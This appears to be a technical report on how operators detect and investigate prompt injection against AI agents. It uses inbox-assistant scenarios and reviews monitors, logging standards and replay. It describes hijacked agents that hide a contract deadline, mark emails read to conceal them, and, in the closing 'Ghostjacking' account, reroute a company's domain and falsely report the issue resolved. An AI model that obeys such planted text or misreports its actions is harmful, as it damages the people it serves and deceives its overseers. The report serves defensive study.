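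Ren and colleagues asked four open-weight models to detect poisoned cases on three sets of questions. They report AUROC and F1, a score that combines precision with the true-positive rate. The test had equal numbers of poisoned and clean cases. If the models gave yes-or-no answers, then

AUROC = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2,

F1 = 2 × true-positive rate / (1 + true-positive rate + false-positive rate).

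Solving these for the two rates gives approximate ranges across the three sets:

| Judge | Poisoned cases flagged | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | almost 100% | 92–95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67–84% | 4–13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44–61% | 14–18% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98–99% | 85–91% |

Two of the judges flagged nearly everything. On one set of questions, the best judge caught 74% of the poisoned cases with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. At those rates, it would raise about 15 true alerts and 380 false ones if there were 20 poisoned cases among 10,000 clean ones. Stronger models might do better, but this test was also easier than case B in one respect, because three of the five documents were genuine and a judge could notice that they disagreed with the poisoned ones.

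Judges do better when they only have to identify which document caused a wrong answer. Gerami and colleagues tested three models on this task, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and they found the poisoned document 73 to 87% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Every case had a wrong answer and one poisoned document out of five, so the result is more relevant to investigating a known error than to detecting one.

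Ren and colleagues got better results by examining how the answering model divided its attention among the documents. Poisoned documents attracted a disproportionate share, and a classifier that used this pattern reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.93. The classifier requires access to the model's internals. In case B, only one email mentions the contract, so an honest version of that email would probably attract most of the attention too.

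### Comparing with an outside record

The signed contract gives the deadline as Friday, and the false email can't change that. A software check would have to find the right contract, extract the deadline and compare it with the one in the summary. In case B, the mismatch between Friday and next Wednesday would be obvious.

To catch case C, the software has to start from the record, list the contracts due soon, and check that the summary mentions each one. If it only looked up the deadlines that the summary mentions, it would confirm the expense report deadline and find nothing wrong.

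This check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works whether the email was malicious or mistaken. For the same reason, an alert doesn't show the cause, which could also be a misreading by the assistant.

Records can be out of date. If the supplier and the user agree to postpone the contract, the summary may be right while the record still shows Friday. Suppose an office checks 10,000 correct dates and 20 false ones against its records, 2% of which are out of date. The check catches all 20 false dates but also raises about 200 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. Each alarm is quick to investigate, though, because it gives two dates and two sources to compare.

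Keeping the records is the larger burden. Someone has to enter every contract, give the software access to it, and make sure that "the supply contract" in an email is matched to the right document. If people did this for every deadline, the assistant would have few left to find, so the effort is easier to justify for a few high-stakes items, such as contracts and changes to a supplier's bank details.

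The record must also be independent of the agent's inputs. If the assistant fills the office's contract calendar by copying dates from emails, the false email will change both the calendar and the summary, so the two will agree.

Many things an agent reads have no outside record to check them against. When a colleague emails to ask for comments by Monday, the deadline may appear only in that email. People also use agents to find out things nobody in the office has recorded yet, such as what a competitor announced this morning. Sometimes the user can check by asking someone. In case B, calling the supplier at the phone number in the signed contract would reveal the false date within a few minutes, but in case C the user has no reason to call after reading the summary.

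## Do the agent's actions give it away?

An attacker who hijacks an agent usually wants it to do something, such as send a file, move money or hide an email. The agent's answer may look ordinary, but its tool calls should differ from those it would have made for its user. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) calls this the drift hypothesis: a run starts normally, but the agent's actions drift towards the attacker's goal after it reads planted text.

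A monitor can look for drift in an agent's behaviour by comparing a run with earlier ones, labelling each step, setting out decoys that an uncorrupted agent has no reason to touch, or tracing where the contents of each tool call came from. In published tests, the best of these monitors catch over 90% of hijacked runs with few false alarms. They do worse on unfamiliar tasks and are poorly suited to detecting a false summary if the agent did nothing unusual to produce it.

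### Comparing a run with past runs

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of an agent's normal runs. The operator's software turns each past run into a list of numbers, works out the usual range for each, and raises an alert when a number from a new run falls outside its range. Obvious things to track are the number of tool calls, the amount of data sent and where it goes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses ten numbers, including run length, how many different tools the agent called, and the share of calls with names containing words like "send" or "delete". According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), other detectors also use timing, the order of actions and the flow of data.

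Suppose the inbox assistant has never marked an email as read in 200 clean mornings. In case C it does, so the monitor raises an alert. But if the user asks it to mark newsletters as read on 30% of mornings, the same rule would flag 30% of clean runs. If the monitor checks only whether the assistant marks email as read, the largest possible difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates falls from about 1 to 0.70. In case B, the assistant fetches the mail and writes a summary, just as it does on a clean morning, so the monitor's measurements are the same.

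The agent's actions can also be checked against its own plan. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a platform that compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it called, and lists any that were unplanned or missing. In case C, marking mail as read would be unplanned if the assistant made its plan before reading the mail.

Detectors that rely on simple features miss many hijacked runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained one as a comparison for their own detector, using six features of each run, including its length, the number of outside recipients and a count of suspicious words. It caught 57.9% of hijacked runs and flagged 9.0% of ordinary clean ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier trace classifier with a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and TraceAegis, which has an F1 above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for every scenario.

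### Labelling each step

DriftNet processes the steps in order instead of adding them up. For each step, it takes the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments passed to the tool and the result it returned. An existing language model converts this text into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the email and web addresses in the arguments, mainly whether they are outside the user's known contacts.

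A small transformer then processes all the steps together, so a later step can affect how it labels an earlier one. It estimates the probability that the run is hijacked and gives each step one of four labels: benign, injection point (where the planted text arrives), hijacked, or failed injection (where the agent resists planted text).

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on 9,081 runs from AgentDrift, a set of simulated email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They tested it once, on 1,722 runs with task templates that didn't appear in training:

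| Kind of run | Flagged by the six-feature classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked from the injection to the end | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Hijacked for one or two steps, then back to the task | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Hijacked some steps after the injection | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Planted instruction that the agent resisted | 17.0% | 0% |
| Clean, with suspicious-looking content | 8.3% | 2.9% |
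| Ordinary clean run | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet also found the exact injection point in 98.7% of hijacked runs, so an operator would know which source to distrust and which later actions to check. But in an office with 20 hijacked runs and 10,000 clean ones, its 1.5% false-positive rate would produce about 150 false alarms.

The test was easier than real traffic in several ways. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, generated every run, and no run was longer than 11 steps. Names in the text also revealed some of the answers. A rule based only on which fictional world a run belongs to classifies 86.9% of runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the most common answer. DriftNet may have learned some of these names, although they can't explain how well it labels the steps within a run. The agent's written reasoning may also help DriftNet. In one training example, the agent cites a security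 requirement and concludes that it should send the customer's sensitive information for verification. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction without commenting on it would probably be harder to catch.

DriftNet missed 12 of the 775 hijacked runs. In 11 of these, the agent's hijacked actions involved no outside address. For example, it froze a card or moved an email to a folder. Marking the contract email as read in case C is the same kind of action. Some of the misses may be labelling errors, because in 9 of the 12 the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction. Lowering the alert threshold would hardly help, since DriftNet gave 11 of the missed runs a probability of being hijacked below 0.12.

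### Fake tools and credentials

A monitor can use decoys to detect a corrupted agent without knowing what normal behaviour looks like, by raising an alert whenever an agent touches something that no uncorrupted agent should touch. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds three fake tools to the agent's list, including one whose name suggests that it sends data to an attacker's server. If the agent calls a fake tool, it receives an error and the operator is alerted. *AgentShield* also plants five fake credentials, such as a password and an access key, and checks every outgoing call for them. A third check, which doesn't use decoys, compares the arguments in real tool calls with an allowlist of bank accounts, email domains and web addresses.

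On AgentDojo, AgentShield detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 clean runs with GPT-4o-mini. Rassul and Rashid didn't measure false alarms with the other models.

Most alerts came from the allowlist, which fired 458 times across four models, compared with 82 times for the fake tools. The fake credentials caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files that contained them. The number of successful attacks is unclear. In a comparison without AgentShield, Rassul and Rashid report that attacks on GPT-5-mini never succeeded in 512 runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 125 successes above.

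The 485 clean runs were 97 tasks repeated five times. Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.79%, but their calculation treats the repeats as independent. With 97 independent runs, the same formula gives an upper limit of 3.8%. A real office would also keep dealing with new suppliers and customers who aren't on the allowlist yet.

Because AgentShield doesn't read the planted text, it can work in languages where input filters fail. In the same study, a classifier from ProtectAI flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish text and 75.0% of harmless Arabic text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught only about 1% of attacks in English, Kurdish or Arabic.

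Rassul and Rashid also wrote attacks that took AgentShield's defences into account. AgentShield detected all 43 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, but missed 7 of the 41 that succeeded against two open-weight models.

They then used runs that had triggered the fake tools to train a classifier on 30 features of the agent's behaviour. It had an F1 of 0.990 on models it hadn't been trained on. But they tested it only on hijacks that triggered a trap, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch hijacks that don't. In case C, the assistant uses a real tool on a real email and touches no decoy, so AgentShield would probably not raise an alert.

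### Where did each argument come from?

An email to an approved recipient can still be the result of an attack. In one simulated office, the user sometimes asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily White. In an attack, the user asks it only to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has planted text instructing it to email Lily. An allowlist of recipients has to permit both emails or block both. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes them by whether Lily's address came from the user's request or from a tool return that an outsider could have written.

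Agent-Sentry has the agent report where it got each argument in a tool call and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these notes before running the tool and builds a graph that links each value to its source. A classifier uses 17 features of the graph to estimate the probability that the proposed action is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or more.

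In between, it allows actions if their sensitive values are familiar from past clean runs and come from trusted sources. An LLM judge decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request. This helps when, for example, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, because an unfamiliar account number from that file may be what the user wants.

Sequeira and Iqbal tested Agent-Sentry on seven simulated agents, using 3,299 clean runs and 2,081 successful attacks. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and 3.6% of the clean runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge. On the same data, Progent, a system of fixed rules, blocked 97.7% of the attacks but also 30.8% of the clean runs.

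The results were much worse on 126 clean runs of hand-written tasks that the classifier hadn't seen in training. Agent-Sentry still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it also blocked 35.6% of the clean runs, including more than half of the shopping agent's. Many of these tasks told the agent to take every important detail from a file or web page, so legitimate actions had the same provenance as injected ones. Others used sequences of tools that were new to the classifier. A simpler version with hand-written detectors did better, blocking 95.0% of attacks and 20.9% of clean runs.

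The agent also reports the provenance itself, so some of the evidence comes from a system that may be hijacked. The software checks, for instance, whether a value attributed to the user appears in the request. Sequeira and Iqbal say such checks reduce the dependence on the agent's reports but don't eliminate it.

Rassul and Rashid, as well as Pinjari and Saint-Germain, discuss MELON, a detector that runs the agent again without the user's task instead of questioning the agent. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the data its tools returned probably caused the call. The second run doubles the computation, and Rassul and Rashid report a false-positive rate of 9.28%.

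In case C, Agent-Sentry might well stop the agent from marking the contract email as read, because the user asked only for a summary. The email would then stay unread, and its alert might lead someone to the planted instruction. But the summary would still omit the deadline unless someone acted on the alert.

### Who decides that a run was compromised?

All these detection rates depend on how researchers decide which runs are hijacked. Sequeira and Iqbal count an action as malicious if its tool and arguments match the attacker's target. The match is fairly clear for a bank transfer, but harder to judge when an agent follows only part of an instruction.

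*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on a benchmark of 40 programming and system administration tasks and 56 attacks, and scored the runs in two ways. Automatic checks look for effects such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. A GPT-4o-mini judge also reads the trace and labels the run as compromised, not compromised or a refusal. Planted text counts as a compromise only if it influences what the agent does or decides.

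Without defences, the judge found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and the automatic checks found 15.4%. Across all the attack runs, including those with defences, the two methods disagreed 10.8% of the time. In about three quarters of the disagreements, only the judge reported a compromise. A manual review of 50 disagreements suggested that in these cases the agent had often begun to follow the attacker's instruction without finishing. When only the automatic checks reported one, an action the agent took for its legitimate task had often happened to match what the checks were looking for.

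Three people then labelled 219 runs without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.85), but the judge agreed less well with their consensus (kappa 0.53). It missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied. A majority vote of three judges from different companies did far better (kappa 0.92) and found 95% of the compromised runs. The researchers deliberately included many runs on which the judges disagreed, so the single judge probably does better on typical runs.

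Mistakes like these can make a good detector look bad. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are compromised, and the judge labels only 120 of them as compromised, with no false positives. A perfect detector would flag all 200, but 80 of those would count as false alarms under the judge's labels, for a false-positive rate of 80 out of 880, or 9%. A detector that learned to make the same mistakes as the judge would appear better.

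### Information on its way out

OpenAI uses a narrower approach, source-and-sink analysis, which doesn't require deciding whether an agent has been hijacked. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so the operator can put a check at the sink even without recognising every malicious source.

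OpenAI reports that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT are meant to extract secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. A check called Safe Url is designed to detect when information the assistant learned in the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another approach.

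An agent can leak private information through a web address. When it opens a link, the site receives the full address, including any private text in it. This can also happen in the background when the agent loads an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check for such leaks. A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, records public web addresses. Before the agent opens an address, the software looks for an exact match in the crawler's list. If it finds one, the address existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can open it. Otherwise, the software has the agent try a different site or warns the user.

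A list of trusted sites would be simpler, but OpenAI points out that a trusted site can forward a visitor elsewhere. A strict list would also cause many false alarms, which could teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

The exact-match rule also raises false alarms. An OpenAI help page describes a link to a car search service that would reveal that the user lives in London. A user looking for a car may want to share that. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation of every link to sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them. OpenAI's descriptions of the check give no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

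### Routine actions and quiet summaries

Judging from how each monitor works, these are the likely results for the two corrupted inboxes:

| Monitor | Case B: false date | Case C: hidden deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural baseline | No alert | Alert, if the assistant rarely marks mail as read |
| DriftNet | No alert | Uncertain, because the action involves no outside address |
| AgentShield | No alert | No alert |
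| Agent-Sentry | No alert | Probably blocks the attempt to mark the email as read |
| Safe Url | No alert | No alert |

Case B produces no alerts because the assistant uses its usual tools and sends the summary only to the user. In case C, the tool calls would also look normal if the planted email had only asked the assistant to omit the deadline. DriftNet might still recognise the planted text in the tool return, but the agent's actions would provide no evidence of the attack. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude attacks like this from what Agent-Sentry is meant to stop, and give an incorrect email summary as an example. An agent that mainly reads and reports can do a lot of harm that action monitors aren't built to catch.

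Harmful actions can also be routine for the agent. An assistant that pays a company's invoices reads a file, copies out an account number and makes a transfer, whether the invoice is real or fake. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their judge won't reliably block a convincing fake. Rassul and Rashid say that AgentShield can't flag an action that uses an approved tool and an approved recipient.

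The operator could flag every payment to a new account. Suppose the assistant pays 40 invoices each working day, 3 of them to new accounts, and one fake invoice arrives each year. The rule would flag about 750 honest payments each year, plus the fake one if its account was new. This may be worthwhile, since someone can call each new supplier before the money is sent. But the agent's behaviour would only show which payments to check, and the operator would still need the call to detect the fraud.

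### When normal behaviour changes

General-purpose agents have a wide range of honest behaviour. An assistant might make two tool calls to check a calendar and sixty to plan a trip. Suppose an attack adds three calls to a run. If the number of calls follows a bell curve, the largest possible difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates is

2Φ(d / 2) − 1,

where d is the number of extra calls divided by the standard deviation, and Φ is the function used earlier for the hidden-state probes. For an assistant with a single task and a standard deviation of 1 call, the limit is 0.87. For a general assistant with a standard deviation of 12 calls, it is 0.10. A separate baseline for each kind of task would help, but the operator would have to sort the requests correctly and collect enough clean runs of each kind.

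Model updates also change what is normal. Suppose the single-task assistant averages 5 calls and the monitor flags runs with more than 7, which on the bell curve is about 2.3% of clean runs. If a new version of the model averages 6 calls, the monitor will flag about 16% of clean runs. The operator can calculate a new baseline, but this takes time, and any undetected attack in the new data becomes part of that baseline.

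Changing the software that runs the model can also have a large effect on how an agent behaves. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in one agent program and tried them in Claude Code or Codex with the same models and tasks. Only 22% worked again. Chance explains some of the drop, because they had picked attacks that succeeded the first time. Still, a baseline from one program may be a poor guide to an agent's behavior in another.

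Sequeira and Iqbal expect operators to keep updating Agent-Sentry with new runs. They designed it for agents with a specific use, such as managing email, not for general-purpose assistants.

### Narrower tasks and permissions

Restricting an agent to a few tasks makes its uncorrupted runs more alike, so unusual actions stand out more. The agent also needs fewer permissions. If the inbox assistant only writes summaries, it doesn't need a tool that marks mail as read. Without that tool, the planted email in case C couldn't make the contract email look as if the user had already opened it.

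However, removing the tool also removes the one unusual action in case C. An operator could preserve that evidence by leaving the tool on the list but allowing its use only when the user's request calls for it. The software would block and report any other attempt. The tool would then work much like one of AgentShield's decoys, except that an honest assistant might occasionally try to use it to be helpful.

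Strict limits can make an agent much less useful. The CaMeL system uses the user's request to work out which actions and data flows to permit. In Sequeira and Iqbal's comparison, it blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of clean runs. Users often ask for things that nobody can plan in advance, such as dealing with whatever a customer's email requires.

The inbox assistant would lose little usefulness if the operator allowed it only to read mail, because a daily summary needs no other permission. But the operator can't take away its ability to leave something out of the summary, since choosing what to include is the assistant's job.

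## What can logs show afterwards?

On Monday, the user in case C learns that the supply contract has lapsed. No monitor raised an alert and last week's summary looks ordinary, so someone has to work out what happened from whatever records the software kept. A full record can show what the assistant read and did, but not whether an email was true, and it may not show which of the forty emails changed the summary. Many operators have far less than a full record, because a widely used standard leaves the text out of records by default.

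### Why the health signals stay normal

Operators collect logs, metrics and traces. In Microsoft's definitions for AI systems, logs record each interaction, including the prompt, response, time, and the tools and data sources involved. Metrics are measurements such as response time, error counts and tokens used. A trace puts the events of one request in order, from the first prompt to the final response. These records give operators observability, the ability to work out what a system is doing from the data it emits.

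In an example from Microsoft's 2026 guidance, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page containing hidden instructions and passes the content back. The email agent treats it as trusted input and forwards sensitive documents to people who shouldn't have them. Throughout, the usual health metrics "stay green", with no failures, errors or alerts.

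Error rate, latency and uptime can all stay normal during this attack. The error rate counts requests that fail, but here the web page loads, the research agent replies and the mail server accepts the message. Latency is the time a request takes, and forwarding a document to a stranger takes no longer than forwarding it to a colleague. Uptime is the share of time the service is available, and it doesn't fall because the attacker needs the service to keep running.

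The mail server probably keeps its own list of sent messages, so an administrator could discover that documents went to the wrong address even without a record of how the software assembled each agent's context. Microsoft therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the compromise can't be detected or reconstructed without that record. But the server's list wouldn't show why the documents went there, and the administrator might suspect the user whose account sent them.

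### What a trace has to contain

Microsoft recommends recording much more than the health metrics. Applied to the inbox assistant, its main items would be these:

| Item | Example from case C | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full context at each step | All forty emails, as the model received them | What did the assistant read? |
| Provenance, meaning where each piece of content came from | The sender of each email, and whether the operator trusts that source | Who could have written it? |
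| Tool arguments and returns | Which email the assistant marked as read | What did it do? |
| Permissions | The assistant could change the mailbox as well as read it | What else could it have done? |
| An identifier that links runs | The same identifier on every morning's run | Did anything carry over from an earlier run? |

The linking identifier matters because an agent can keep information between runs. Under Microsoft's rule, the records should stay linked for as long as the agent's memory or state lasts. Suppose a planted email leads the assistant to save a note that the supplier is unimportant. If the note leads to a bad summary a month later, the trace of that run would contain the note but not the email. The investigator would need the identifier to find the earlier run.

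Logs also have to keep the original source of a text when one agent passes it to another. If the email agent's record gives the source of the poisoned text only as "research agent", an investigator who reads that record alone won't learn that a stranger's web page was involved.

An opinion piece in Business News This Week, which promotes a security product from Check Point, similarly argues that ordinary security logs record the action, while the context that made it seem reasonable may be spread over half a dozen systems. The piece proposes recording the origin, trustworthiness, purpose, freshness and sensitivity of each item of context, as well as which decision it influenced. Software can record an email's origin and date as it arrives, but the email's influence is much harder to record because nothing in the agent loop measures it.

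### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for logs, metrics and traces. Microsoft recommends its conventions for generative AI. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the kind of operation and the provider to be recorded for every model call, plus the type of error if the call fails. Recommended fields include the model that responded, the temperature, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. Software should add a conversation identifier when one is readily available, so in some systems nothing will link one run to the next.

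Under the conventions, recording software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the operator turns this on. Tool arguments, tool results and lists of retrieved documents are also opt-in. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for this kind of record, reports that there is no public timeline for a stable version of the conventions. In August 2026, TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, still described content capture as opt-in.

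This default is reasonable because the text is often large and sensitive, and storing it can be expensive or conflict with privacy rules. For production systems where these are concerns, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

Even content capture doesn't record everything in the table above. The standard fields for running a tool don't include the permissions in force. The minimum entry for a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, neither of which shows whether the source is trustworthy.

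### A trace of case C

Here is what an investigator might find for case C, with content capture off and on:

| Step | Default record | With content capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model call, with token counts | The developer's instructions, the user's request for a summary, and the model's call to the mail tool |
| 2 | The mail tool ran without an error | Forty emails. Email 12 gives the contract deadline as Friday. Email 31 tells the assistant to leave out that deadline and mark email 12 as read |
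| 3 | A model call, with token counts | The model's call to the tool that marks mail as read |
| 4 | The marking tool ran without an error | Argument: email 12. Result: success |
| 5 | A model call that ended normally | "One deadline: expense report on Thursday." |

The only entry in the default record that might interest an investigator is that the assistant marked an email as read. The record doesn't show which email or why. In case B it would be even less useful, since it would show the same steps as on a clean morning and roughly the same token counts.

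The full record supports firmer conclusions, but not about everything:

| Claim | Does the full trace establish it? |
|---|---|
| The model received email 31 before it marked email 12 as read | Yes |
| The user asked only for a summary | Yes |
| The summary left out a deadline that was in the mail | Yes |
| Email 31 led the assistant to mark email 12 as read | Very likely, because email 31 asked for exactly that and the user didn't |
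| Email 31 led the assistant to leave out the deadline | Likely, but the assistant sometimes leaves out deadlines by mistake |
| The person named as the sender wrote email 31 | No |
| The contract was really due on Friday | No |

Microsoft says this level of detail can help a security team distinguish a model error from an attack on trusted input, and in case C it does. In case B, the full trace shows that the assistant copied the date correctly, but the investigator would still need the signed contract to learn that the date was false.

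### A proposal for security logging

In a February 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed record designed for finding attacks. They list 14 categories of threat, and for each they plan to set out the routes an attack can take, the evidence to collect and an audit log that combines that evidence. The scheme is an untested proposal.

The entry on prompt injection covers three routes: the user's own prompt, retrieved documents, and tool outputs. The logging system would store the prompt and check it for phrases meant to override earlier instructions. For each retrieved document, it would record the address, search rank, source, author, age and a hash of the retrieved passage. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and in practice any change to the text changes it. If an attacker edits the passage on a web page after the agent has read it, an investigator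 can tell from the hash that the text has changed. The original can't be recovered from the hash, so seeing what the agent read also requires a saved copy.

The scheme checks the format of tool outputs and uses a classifier to flag a shift from data to instructions. It also logs each output's position in the context, because models are more likely to follow text near the end.

Some of these signals would work poorly for the inbox assistant. Zhang and colleagues assume that services return structured data, where a command would be a strong sign of poisoning, but emails often contain legitimate requests. The position of the text wouldn't help either, since the agent's software adds every tool return to the end of the context, including in case A. In case B, the false email contains no instruction, has the right format and matches its hash.

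The scheme could still be useful afterwards. Suppose an investigator has found email 31 and wants to know who else received it. Searching the log for its hash would find every run that retrieved exactly the same text. An attacker could avoid this by changing a word in each copy, but then the investigator could search by sender or date.

### Which step, and which email?

In a long trace, the step that looks wrong may come well after the step that caused it. The user in case C complains about the summary at step 5, but the planted text arrived at step 2. DriftNet, the step-labelling detector from the previous section, nearly always found the injection point, but in simulated runs of at most 11 steps. By contrast, Hugging Face's reconstruction of an attack on its systems by OpenAI's test agents covers 17,600 actions, according to Business News This Week. (Those agents were the attackers, so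 this is a guide to the length of a record, not to the difficulty of finding planted text.)

Even a reader with the whole trace can miss a hijacking. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a single LLM judge often missed hijackings, although three judges voting together missed few.

Finding the responsible document, sometimes called context attribution, has had mixed success. The models that Gerami and colleagues tested usually found the poisoned document behind a wrong answer, but they had only five documents to choose from. A random guess would have been right 20% of the time, compared with 2.5% if there had been forty emails to choose from.

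That test also guaranteed that one document was poisoned, which an investigator can't assume. Suppose an office has 100 bad summaries, 20 of them caused by planted emails. If a model names one email for every bad summary and is right 80% of the time when there is a planted one, it will be right for 16 summaries and wrong for the other 84, including the 80 that no planted email caused.

A more direct method is to remove each email in turn and measure the change:

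effect of email i = omission rate with all the mail − omission rate without email i.

With ten runs for the full inbox and ten for each of the forty versions, this takes 410 runs. This method can still give the wrong answer when inputs overlap. If two planted emails each tell the assistant to omit the contract and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both will seem harmless. If the attack needs both emails, removing either one restores the deadline, so each will appear to be the whole cause. Testing all 780 pairs would reveal both patterns but would take another 7,800 runs.

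An investigator can save computation by using attention to narrow the search, as AgentWatcher does, and then removing only the passages that received the most. But a legitimate email about the contract would also receive a lot of attention.

### What replay can and can't establish

Replay means running the agent again from its records. An investigator who suspects email 31 can replay the morning's run without it and see whether the deadline still appears.

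The safest way to do the rerun is to give the model the recorded tool returns instead of access to the real mailbox, which has changed since Thursday, partly because of the attack. If the mail tool fetches only unread messages, a live rerun won't include the contract email, and the summary will omit the deadline even without email 31. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that email 31 didn't cause the omission.

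Recorded returns help only while the agent repeats its earlier calls. In Microsoft's example, an email agent that receives clean research may ask the research agent a new question. The record contains no answer to it, so the investigator has to run the tool live or make up a return, and the replay becomes partly a simulation.

The investigator also needs the same model, instructions and settings. OpenTelemetry's optional fields can record the model version, temperature and random seed, but if the provider has withdrawn that version, a replay can only show how a different model behaves. The Thinking Machines experiment showed that outputs can vary even when everything is the same, so the investigator has to run the replay several times.

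Suppose the assistant omits the deadline in nine of ten replays with email 31 and in none of ten without it. If the email had no effect, the chance that all nine omissions would fall in the replays with the email is about 1 in 17,000. This result is strong evidence that email 31 makes omissions more common on this inbox.

It is a separate question whether the email caused the omission on that particular Thursday. Let r₁ be the omission rate with the email and r₀ the rate without it. If the email never prevents an omission that would otherwise have happened, then

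probability that the email caused a given omission = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

With r₁ at 90% and r₀ at the 4% used earlier, this is about 96%. The planted memory note in the earlier example raised the omission rate only from 4% to 10%, which gives 60%. About four of every ten omissions made with the note in place would therefore have happened without it. More replays would measure the two rates more precisely, but they wouldn't identify which omissions the note caused.

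Replay also can't show whether an input was true. If the investigator in case B removes the false email, "next Wednesday" disappears from the summary, and if they change the date in the email to Friday, the summary changes to Friday. This shows that the assistant got the date from the email, but the summary would change in the same way if the original date had been true.

The assistant's explanation of why it left out the contract would be weak evidence, because the model would generate a plausible answer from the same context, including the planted email.

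### Gaps in the record

Some events are never logged. OpenTelemetry's automatic recording may not cover a company's own tools, so its conventions encourage developers to add recording for those tools by hand. If a developer forgets one, the default log shows one model call followed by the next, with no sign that a tool ran in between. If content capture is on, the tool call would usually still appear in the next messages the model received.

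Operators also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. Suppose an office keeps the traces of all runs that produced an error and 5% of the others. The run in case C produced no error, so there is a 95% chance that its trace is gone. OpenTelemetry's design for separate storage avoids this problem, because the software can send the text to storage whether or not it keeps the trace.

Logs can also lose parts of long texts, because software may shorten messages before recording them and storage systems often have size limits. If each email is about 1,000 characters long and the log keeps only the first 4,000 characters of a tool return, it will contain the first four of the forty emails, and email 31 will be missing.

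Corrupted output looks normal, so months can pass before anyone investigates, and the records may have been deleted by then. Suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. An office that deletes traces after 30 days will still have the relevant one in 39% of cases. Keeping traces for 90 days raises this to 78%, and 180 days to 95%. A planted memory can make the delay even longer, so it would be sensible to keep the trace of any run that writes to memory for as long as that memory exists.

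Longer retention conflicts with privacy. A full trace of the inbox assistant is a second copy of someone's mail, including messages from people who never agreed to have them copied. Microsoft recommends setting rules in advance for what to capture and keep, encrypting the data and restricting access to it. An operator can also remove personal details before storage, but this may destroy evidence. If the software blanks out names and dates in case B, the trace will no longer contain the false date an investigator would need to find.

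The record may also be unreliable if the agent could alter it. Ordinary software around the model writes the inbox assistant's log, so a planted email can't make the assistant alter the log when its only tools fetch mail and mark it as read. A coding agent that can edit files on the same computer might be able to change or delete its own log. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry (logs, metrics and traces) as a threat. Copying each event to another machine as it happens, under an account the agent can't use, would protect everything recorded before the tampering.

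Some log entries record only what the agent reported, so they can be false even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, an agent might report that it copied an account number from the user's request when it didn't. The mail server's record of who marked email 12 as read would be better evidence, since the assistant didn't write it.

### When the log carries the attack

A log that preserves evidence word for word also preserves any instructions in it. This became a practical problem once companies began using agents to read their security logs.

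In August 2026, the Israeli security company Tenet demonstrated an attack of this kind at the DEF CON hacker conference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how the attack worked with Cloudflare's website firewall. The firewall blocked a malicious web request and recorded its text. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent obeyed an instruction in that text. It changed the domain settings of the analyst's company to point to the attacker, then reported the issue as resolved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, this would let an attacker quietly reroute the company's web traffic and email.

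Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, says that the attack "worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code". If that means nine of ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Even so, Tenet's demonstration shows that a firewall can block an attack and still deliver the attacker's words to an agent.

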